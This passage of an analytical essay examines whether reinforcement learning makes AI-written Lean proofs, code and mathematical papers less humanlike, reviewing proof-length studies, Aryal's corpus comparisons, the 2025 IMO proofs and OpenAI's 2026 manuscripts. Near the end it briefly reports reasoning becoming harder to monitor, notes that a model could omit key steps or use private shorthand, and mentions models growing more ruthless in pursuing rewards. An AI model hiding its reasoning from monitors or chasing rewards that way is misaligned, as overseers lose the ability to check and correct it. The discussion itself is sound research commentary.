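These figures are averages of the percentage saved on each proof. Longer proofs were harder to shorten. Mean length fell by 78% on miniF2F, from 334 tokens to 75, and by 45% on PutnamBench, from 1,468 to 811.

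Removing tactics that did nothing cut the miniF2F proofs only from 334 tokens to 302, so most of the saving came from finding shorter ways to prove the same theorems. The original provers could therefore have received the same correctness scores with much shorter proofs. Similarly, with VARL, small bug fixes could pass the tests about as often as complete rewrites.

Gu and colleagues attribute the long proofs to the reward, which depended only on whether a proof was correct and so didn't discourage redundant steps or needlessly powerful automation. This reasonably explains why the length went uncorrected, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused it. Gu and colleagues don't compare these provers with versions of the same models that had no such training. A language model might write long proofs even before reinforcement learning, just as language models produced bloated code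 in several of the program searches.

Another of their experiments suggests that the way a model revises its work contributes to the length. When an attempted simplification failed, they asked Goedel-Prover-V2 to repair it. On PutnamBench, most of the successful repairs were longer than the original proofs. If a model repairs proofs by adding material, long proofs can accumulate even though the reward doesn't favour length directly.

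Shortening a proof may also not make it more humanlike. Gu and colleagues trained their system to minimize length, and a proof that uses one obscure automatic command may be very short but unlike anything a mathematician would choose. To learn whether the original proofs were unusual in being unnecessarily long, we would need to run the same system on human proofs of similar theorems and compare how much it shortens each set.

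An older result suggests that machine-written proofs don't have to be long. Aryal, Han and colleagues (2021), who built the first language-model prover for Lean, found that more than a third of its proofs were shorter than mathlib's own and produced smaller proof terms. That prover appeared before Seed-Prover and today's other heavily trained systems, so the contrast fits the idea that later training made proofs longer. This evidence is weak, though, because the provers also differ in many other ways, and a prover may succeed mainly on theorems with short proofs.

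### OpenAI's library beside two kinds of human code

Aryal made the most detailed comparison of machine and human proofs. OpenAI has published a library of 524 projects of mathematics written by one of its models, with informal manuscripts as well as Lean proofs. Aryal randomly chose 96 of these projects, which contain about 36,000 theorems, and compiled them against the same version of mathlib.

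The study also includes human code from two research projects outside mathlib. One formalizes Carleson's theorem, a result in analysis, and the other formalizes sphere eversion, which turns a sphere inside out.

Aryal is the paper's only author, and a coding agent, Claude Code, wrote all the software under Aryal's direction. The paper reports that several results changed as the work progressed. Aryal checked the measurements against theorems they had to satisfy, which exposed errors in the software before the final run. These checks make the calculations more credible, but they can't make up for a small human sample. The two research efforts supplied only 11 projects, compared with 1,193 from mathlib.

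Aryal first measured how predictable the text was, using a simple statistical model trained on mathlib to predict each token from the previous four. The model's surprisal was 5.15 bits per token on mathlib text held back from training, equivalent to guessing among about 36 equally likely tokens. On OpenAI's text it was 7.00 bits, equivalent to guessing among 128.

About three quarters of the gap came from names. This doesn't establish that OpenAI's model names things differently from people, because human research code scored 6.67 bits, most of the way from mathlib's score to OpenAI's. The parts of the human projects written for later inclusion in mathlib scored 5.15, the same as mathlib. So the measurement mostly reflects how closely code follows mathlib's conventions, which people also don't follow closely unless they have a reason to.

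Differences in subject don't explain the gap with mathlib. OpenAI's library and mathlib share 17 areas of mathematics with at least three projects each, and OpenAI's median project was more surprising than mathlib's in all 17.

Aryal then compared the steps inside the proof terms. Because the corpora contain proofs of different theorems, Aryal used a description of each step, called a *gesture*, that doesn't depend on what the theorem is about. The software deletes the names, reduces each statement to its outermost form, such as "an equation" or "an implication", and records how often the proof uses each hypothesis (never, once or more than once). For example, every argument that derives a = c from a = b and b = c becomes the same gesture, whatever a, b and c are.

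Each project has its own mix of gestures. Aryal used KL divergence to measure how far OpenAI's mixes were from mathlib's. Even two groups of human projects would differ somewhat, so Aryal also drew random sets of 96 mathlib projects and measured their distance from the rest of mathlib. This baseline was 49 bits. OpenAI's projects were 280 bits from mathlib, about 5.8 times as far.

Part of the difference comes from automated tactics. A short command such as "omega", which solves problems in integer arithmetic, can add a long certificate to the proof term to show that its answer is right. These certificates make up 32% of the gestures in OpenAI's proofs and 9% of those in mathlib's. When Aryal counted each certificate as a single step, the distance fell to 3.7 times the baseline. Two other ways of setting aside automatic steps gave 3.4 and 3.9 times the baseline.

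With the tools excluded, human research code fell from 1.8 times its own baseline to 1.1, which is within the range of ordinary variation. On this measure, the research code then resembles mathlib, but OpenAI's library still doesn't.

However, these comparisons don't control for subject matter. The most distinctive pattern in the steps that OpenAI's model wrote itself is long chains of inequalities, but these may just be common in the areas of mathematics it worked on. Before the adjustment for automation, three of the four most distinctive patterns appeared about as often in human research code as in OpenAI's.

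The same is true of several simpler counts. The table gives the median project in each group.

| Measure | Mathlib | Human research code | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per theorem | 18.5 | 29.0 | 27.0 |
| Hypotheses never used | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Intermediate claims per 100 steps | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.20 |
| Intermediate claims never used | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

OpenAI's model and the human research projects both produce longer proofs with more loose ends than mathlib's, so a comparison with mathlib alone would make these traits look specific to the model. Of these four counts, only the rate of intermediate claims distinguishes OpenAI's proofs from those in the human research projects. A randomly chosen OpenAI project has a higher rate of such claims than a randomly chosen human research project 79% of the time.

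Aryal also attributes most of the extra length relative to mathlib to automation. Automation clearly explains much of it, but "most" may be slightly too strong. OpenAI's projects had longer proofs than mathlib's in 87% of random pairings, and still did in 73% when Aryal left out every proof that called automation.

These results help the case for the prior, because several habits that seem mechanical are ordinary in human research code. But the model may not have learned them from people, since unfinished or unreviewed work may contain unused hypotheses whether a person or a model writes it.

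### Intermediate claims that save nothing

An intermediate claim can shorten a proof that uses it several times. Suppose a claim takes 10 steps to prove and the full proof needs it in three places. Writing out those steps every time would take 30 steps. Aryal counts one step for naming a claim and one for each use, so proving it once and referring to it three times takes 10 + 1 + 3 = 14 steps.

If a proof uses the claim only once, naming the claim makes the proof take 12 steps instead of 10. The small example uses the claim that a ≤ c only once, so naming it makes that proof slightly longer. If a proof never uses a claim, all of the claim's steps are wasted.

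Aryal compared each proof of at least ten steps with a version without named claims. In OpenAI's library, 40% of these proofs were larger with their claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib and 26% in human research code. Excluding proofs that called automation barely changed how clearly this redundancy separated OpenAI's library from mathlib.

This is a real difference from both kinds of human code, but the waste is small. Aryal's averages imply that OpenAI's proofs are typically about 5% larger than they would be with the best choice among their existing claims, compared with about 1% for mathlib and 2% for human research code. ProofOptimizer's reductions are much larger because it can replace the whole argument, while Aryal changes only the argument's layout. The two studies also measure different things, since a short command to an automatic solver can produce a very large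 proof term.

In mathlib, 74% of intermediate claims appear only once in the rest of the proof. Such claims save no steps, but they may help a reader, and people presumably write them to show where an argument is going. The figure for OpenAI's library is similar, at 82%. The libraries differ more in how often proofs contain any intermediate claims. In OpenAI's library 47% of proofs do, compared with 17% in mathlib.

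The extra claims may also have helped the model succeed. Breaking a hard theorem into smaller claims lets a prover work on them separately, and a validity check doesn't reward removing the unnecessary ones afterwards. Selection for validity could therefore make intermediate claims more common. Aryal examined only finished proofs from OpenAI's model, so the data can't show whether the extra claims came from this selection or from a habit the model had before reinforcement learning.

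### Repetition that the author could have avoided

Aryal's other main measurement detects the opposite mistake, a missing claim that would have shortened the proof. The software writes out each proof in full, without intermediate claims, and searches it for repeated pieces. It then calculates how much the proof could shrink if every repeated piece worth naming had a name. The *realized compression* is the share of this possible reduction that the author's own claims achieve.

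Suppose a proof takes 100 steps when written out in full, and contains one 10-step piece three times and one 20-step piece twice. Naming the first piece saves 16 steps and naming the second saves 17, so naming both would shorten the proof to 67 steps. Naming only the first would shorten it to 84.

Aryal measures each saving in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two sizes. The author's saving is log₂(100/84) = 0.25 bits and the possible saving is log₂(100/67) = 0.58 bits, so the realized compression is about 44%. For a whole corpus, Aryal adds up the author's savings across all the proofs and divides by the total possible saving.

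| Corpus | All proofs | Proofs without automation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research code | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing | 14% | 33% |

Unneeded claims don't lower these figures, because the calculation first removes any claim that doesn't save space. OpenAI's model therefore states claims that save no space more often than people do, and it also more often repeats steps that a claim would have saved.

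The second column is the fairer comparison, since no author can name a repeated piece inside a certificate that an automatic tactic produces. Without automation, human research code no longer differs clearly from mathlib, but OpenAI's proofs still differ from both. Among proofs that take at least 30 steps when written out in full, mathlib has the higher realized compression in every size group Aryal examined, so proof length doesn't explain the difference either.

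In the simple counts, OpenAI's proofs differ clearly from human research code only in their extra claims. The more detailed measures also show that OpenAI's proofs use those claims less effectively.

Again, the practical difference is smaller than the percentages suggest. On average, mathlib's authors reduced the written-out size of a proof by about 2.0%, when about 2.7% was possible. OpenAI's model reduced it by about 2.4%, when about 7.7% was possible. The model missed a chance to halve the size in only 1.1% of its proofs.

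The measurement also misses much of how mathematicians organize a proof, because it counts two pieces as repeated only if they are identical. A good lemma usually states something general that people apply to different cases, and Aryal's software would not count those cases as repetitions. This use of general lemmas is close to one of the qualities that Caldwell says reviewers care about, so a full comparison of human and machine proofs would have to include it.

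Aryal's sphere packing corpus shows that how humanlike machine-written proofs appear can depend on the measure. An AI agent called Gauss completed this formalization of results about the densest way to pack spheres in high dimensions. Its mix of gestures was only 1.4 times as far from mathlib as the baseline, closer than any other machine-written corpus in the study. But it had the lowest realized compression of any corpus, and half of its proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them. Individual steps can therefore be close to human practice even when they are combined in a less humanlike way.

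## Released models and the dispute over further reinforcement learning

Developers have been using more reinforcement learning with each new generation of models, so if it gradually removes human habits, each generation should write less like people. Comparing released models can show whether style changed but rarely why, because developers keep their training methods secret and usually change many other things between generations.

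Laboratories also often train models on human or automated ratings of their answers, so the tone and layout of a final answer may be scored. A clear answer could therefore come from training on human text or from a reward for clarity. A strange answer is slightly more informative because it shows that training on human text didn't prevent the strangeness, though it doesn't identify the cause.

### Two sets of proofs for the same problems

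In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's IMO and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, unlike AlphaProof, which had used Lean a year earlier. The companies published the proofs, so readers can compare how the two models answered the same problems.

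Problem 1 concerns a triangular grid of points (a, b), where a and b are positive whole numbers that add up to at most n + 1. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny when n lines cover all the points. The answer is 0, 1 or 3.

The proof in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025) begins by showing that the lines that aren't sunny must be packed against the sides of the triangle. Removing them leaves a smaller triangle of points, k on each side, that the k sunny lines must cover by themselves. If k is at least 3, this triangle has 3k − 3 points on its boundary. A sunny line can pass through at most two of them, so 3k − 3 can't be more than 2k, and k can't be more than 3. Checking the small cases then shows that k = 2 is impossible.

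The layout is conventional, with numbered sections, lemmas and a conclusion. Most of the text is in full sentences, but the model writes routine checks as fragments such as "Covered by 0 lines." In Problem 4, it sorts numbers into three "regimes", labelled Growth, Boost and Fixed Point. The labels help the reader, but they may be more typical of language models than of students in an exam.

IMO coordinators officially graded these proofs, according to Google DeepMind (2025). *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a collection of reactions to both results, quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the graders found Google DeepMind's solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark its proofs instead of taking part in the official grading, so there is no comparable official comment on the style of OpenAI's proofs.

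Other readers did compare Google DeepMind's proofs with OpenAI's. The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that Google DeepMind's proofs, like those of every earlier language model, were smooth enough to go into a textbook with little editing. He compared OpenAI's to an informal talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances to himself. Colin Fraser found one of Google DeepMind's proofs difficult but possible to follow, and OpenAI's proof of the same problem impenetrable. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, apologized in advance for its proofs' "distinct style".

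OpenAI's model wrote the stranger prose, but two readers thought its approach to Problem 1 was more ordinary than Google DeepMind's. In the discussion under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a reader with competition experience called OpenAI's solution very human because it took the approach he had used himself and would expect from most people. He found DeepMind's approach less intuitive but neater. A second reader agreed that OpenAI's approach was the usual one but doubted that DeepMind's was much neater. Anyone judging whether a proof is humanlike therefore has to specify whether they mean its prose or its mathematical ideas.

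The ordinary idea isn't strong evidence of human influence, either. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes the five solved problems as having a "just do what's obvious" style. If a problem has an obvious approach, many solvers will take it whatever they learned from, much as AlphaZero arrived at familiar piece values in chess without training on human games.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage joked that OpenAI's model had been "RL'd to within an inch of its life", but reinforcement learning can't by itself explain the difference, because Google DeepMind also trained its model with new reinforcement learning techniques. Google DeepMind also gave its model access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions, which could have supplied a style to copy. OpenAI's training may not have been RLVR in the usual sense, since Wei described it as going beyond clear-cut, verifiable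 rewards. As Marcus complained in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, neither company explained much about how its system worked.

OpenAI may simply not have trained its model to tidy up its final proofs. Commenters on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* noted that most of the sentences in the proofs were not fully grammatical and that the style resembled the model reasoning that Baker and colleagues published in 2025. The model may have written its final proofs in the same shorthand it used for working. In that case, the difference between the two companies would come mainly from how they treated final answers.

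### The manuscripts of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related papers.

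Several mathematicians have complained that the papers are hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a colleague of the writer, a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". The article concludes that even experts can't understand at least some of the papers. In the blog post *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit called the release sloppy "at every level" and suggested that OpenAI should have tried fewer problems and worked on producing readable write-ups. Part of his complaint was about how the company had organized the collection, which isn't evidence about the model's prose.

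Some complaints go beyond style. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, researchers who spoke to The Verge found nonsensical explanations and formulas. OpenAI has also corrected or withdrawn some of the papers. A reader may struggle with a wrong argument even if the model writes well.

The mathematics itself greatly impressed some of the same community. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, told Roberts in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that one of the proofs would have won a person a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. If the results hold up, the released model is far better at finding proofs than at explaining them.

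These reactions came within days of the release, and people are more likely to report a terrible paper than an ordinary one. Nobody seems to have rated a random sample of the manuscripts or compared such a sample with human drafts. The senior mathematician's standard was a journal submission, which human authors usually revise several times before sending. Revision matters to the comparison because, in Aryal's measurements, several apparent oddities of OpenAI's Lean proofs also turned up in human research code that mathlib's reviewers hadn't checked.

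Comparing these papers with OpenAI's earlier ones also doesn't reliably show that its models are getting harder to read. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts for *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a smaller release in August 2026, so any greater clarity in those papers could come from more human editing.

### Reasoning before the answer

Current models usually write a long *reasoning text*, or chain of thought, before their final answer. Training on correctness typically rewards only the answer, so the style of the reasoning is largely unscored. The reasoning is therefore a better place than the polished answer to look for signs that the prior from human text is fading.

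The reasoning still isn't perfectly isolated from training that could affect its style. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to write clear answers may also make its reasoning clearer. Some developers also train models on worked examples of reasoning, or reward consistent use of one language, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-R1. Outsiders often can't see the reasoning itself. With the October manuscripts, for example, OpenAI released only summaries of some of the reasoning, and a summary's style depends on who or what wrote it.

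The reasoning outsiders have seen often has clipped grammar and odd word choices, but most of it is recognizably human language. Some people infer that reinforcement learning has had a fairly small effect so far. They argue that nothing in the reward keeps reasoning legible, so a model shaped mainly by reinforcement learning would produce something closer to random fragments from many languages.

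Legible reasoning shows that training hasn't strongly favoured departures from human language, but it is much weaker evidence of how far training has changed the model in other ways. A reward that ignores legibility doesn't favour illegible text. In the idealized theory, two pieces of reasoning that succeed equally often keep their relative probabilities, so legible reasoning could survive a great deal of reinforcement learning. Ordinary language may also be a good medium for solving problems, in which case replacing it would earn little extra reward.

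In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Monitoring means using a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing or is about to do. OpenAI's statement is a serious concern for anyone who relies on monitoring, but it doesn't measure how humanlike the reasoning's style is. A model could reason in fluent English and leave out the step that matters, or write every step in a private shorthand that a trained observer can decode.

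A change in model architecture could also eliminate reasoning text. A transformer, today's standard architecture, carries long calculations forward mainly by writing tokens and reading them back. Developers chose it partly because it makes pretraining efficient. If reinforcement learning comes to use more compute than pretraining, they may prefer designs that keep intermediate results as internal numbers instead of words. This change would affect working notes much more directly than finished discoveries, because a program or proof would still have to be text for a computer to run or check it.

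### Is human data only a starting point?

People who expect human influence to fade often point to a pattern in game-playing systems. Developers first train a system to imitate people, because learning from nothing is too hard, and then add reinforcement learning. Later they find a method that doesn't need the imitation. AlphaGo began with human games, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed it without them. VPT learned to play Minecraft from videos of people before reinforcement learning improved it, and DreamerV3 later learned the game without human examples. On this view, today's reasoning models are at AlphaGo's stage.

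The history of AlphaGo Zero is accurate, but it doesn't show that long training removes human habits, because AlphaGo Zero never had them. Its success is evidence that developers might one day replace pretrained models. The claim that more reinforcement learning gradually removes the human prior is about models that still start from human text.

Go was also an unusually favourable case. The rules are exact, the program can play millions of games against itself, and every finished game has a winner. A model that began with random weights and tried to prove theorems by writing text would almost never produce a valid proof, so it would have nothing to learn from. Human examples make the search feasible. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero relied on them, because it started from a pretrained model.

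If someone built a model to write programs or proofs without training it on human text, its names, comments and order of argument would probably follow arbitrary conventions, as DORA's play did in Diplomacy, unless developers rewarded readability directly.

### How much each training stage can teach

People on the other side hold that language models still get most of their ability from imitation. They argue this partly by comparing how much information each stage of training supplies.

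In pretraining, a model predicts every token in a text and learns from every error. A text of 10,000 tokens therefore provides 10,000 separate corrections. In RLVR, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then receive a single mark of right or wrong. Such a mark carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if success and failure were equally likely. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the average is

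−0.01 × log₂(0.01) − 0.99 × log₂(0.99) ≈ 0.08 bits

By one rough estimate, reinforcement learning might supply only about 0.01% of the information in training, even if it used half of the computation. Outsiders don't know its real share of the computation, and guesses range from about 20% to more than half.

A second version of the argument counts how much each stage raises the chance of success. Suppose, as an invented example, that random text has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of solving a problem, that pretraining raises it to 0.1%, and that reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. Taking the base-2 logarithm of each increase gives

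pretraining: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

reinforcement learning: log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10 bits

The last ten bits turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds, but pretraining supplied most of the information needed to find the solution.

Yue and colleagues (2025) found that if a model could solve a problem after reinforcement learning, the original model could usually solve it too, given enough attempts. But Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *ProRL* that long reinforcement learning produced solutions that the original model never found.

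The two findings may be easier to reconcile than they seem. Suppose a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row, and the original model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If training raises the success rate at each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem about 36% of the time. This would look like an entirely new ability, although the original model could already take each step some of the time.

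Both experiments used open models that are now old, and laboratories have since trained models with more reinforcement learning. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about the model that wrote the October manuscripts.

### Why a few bits can be enough to change a style

Critics of the information argument reply that some bits matter far more than others. Pretraining stores an immense number of facts that have no bearing on how a model approaches a problem, such as which pastry a bakery is known for. The model's general strategies and dispositions might take up far less information, so a small amount of training could redirect them. Supporters of the argument partly accept this. They think the comparatively small contribution of reinforcement learning has already made models noticeably more ruthless in pursuing rewards.

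The critics' case is particularly strong for style. Suppose a pretrained model writes 0.1% of its proofs as clipped notes and the rest in full sentences. Raising the share of clipped notes to 90% takes the same ten bits as in the earlier calculation. The model can already write such notes, because its training data is full of human examples, so it only has to use them more often.

Training supplies far more than ten bits. In Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment, the model worked through about 22,000 problems. Even with one attempt at each, the marks could have carried up to 22,000 bits, and the model did switch from small repairs to complete rewrites. Training could also supply enough bits to specify a private notation. Replacing 1,000 common expressions, with 1,000 candidates for each replacement, would take only about 10,000 bits.

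The amount of information in the rewards does not guarantee that a model's style will stay human. Most of that information concerns how to get correct answers, and it changes style only if the style is linked to success or if training amplifies an accident of sampling. Clipped notes could easily be linked to success, because they leave more room for reasoning within a token limit. An invented notation seems less likely to help at first, when the model has had no practice with it.

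The information argument is more convincing when applied to the breadth of human habits a model learns, such as naming conventions for thousands of programming libraries and the customary phrasing of many branches of mathematics. Reinforcement learning on a limited set of problems can't teach a replacement for each habit, so many should remain unless changes to shared weights disturb them.

For code, we would therefore expect names and local idioms to outlast habits that affect how often programs pass their tests, such as whether to repair a function or write a new one. For proofs, standard terms should outlast full sentences and helpful explanations. OpenAI's olympiad proofs fit this expectation. Readers objected to their grammar and scattered reassurances but could still recognize ordinary mathematical language. AlphaProof's use of "and" as a variable name doesn't fit as well, though that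 network was trained on very little human Lean code.

Models may also imitate other models rather than people. Developers often train a new model on successful answers from an older one, including answers shaped by reinforcement learning. The new model learns from every token of those answers, so it can quickly pick up a habit that the older model acquired slowly from sparse rewards. A developer could truthfully report that a model learned mostly by imitation even if much of the style it imitated came from another model's reinforcement learning.
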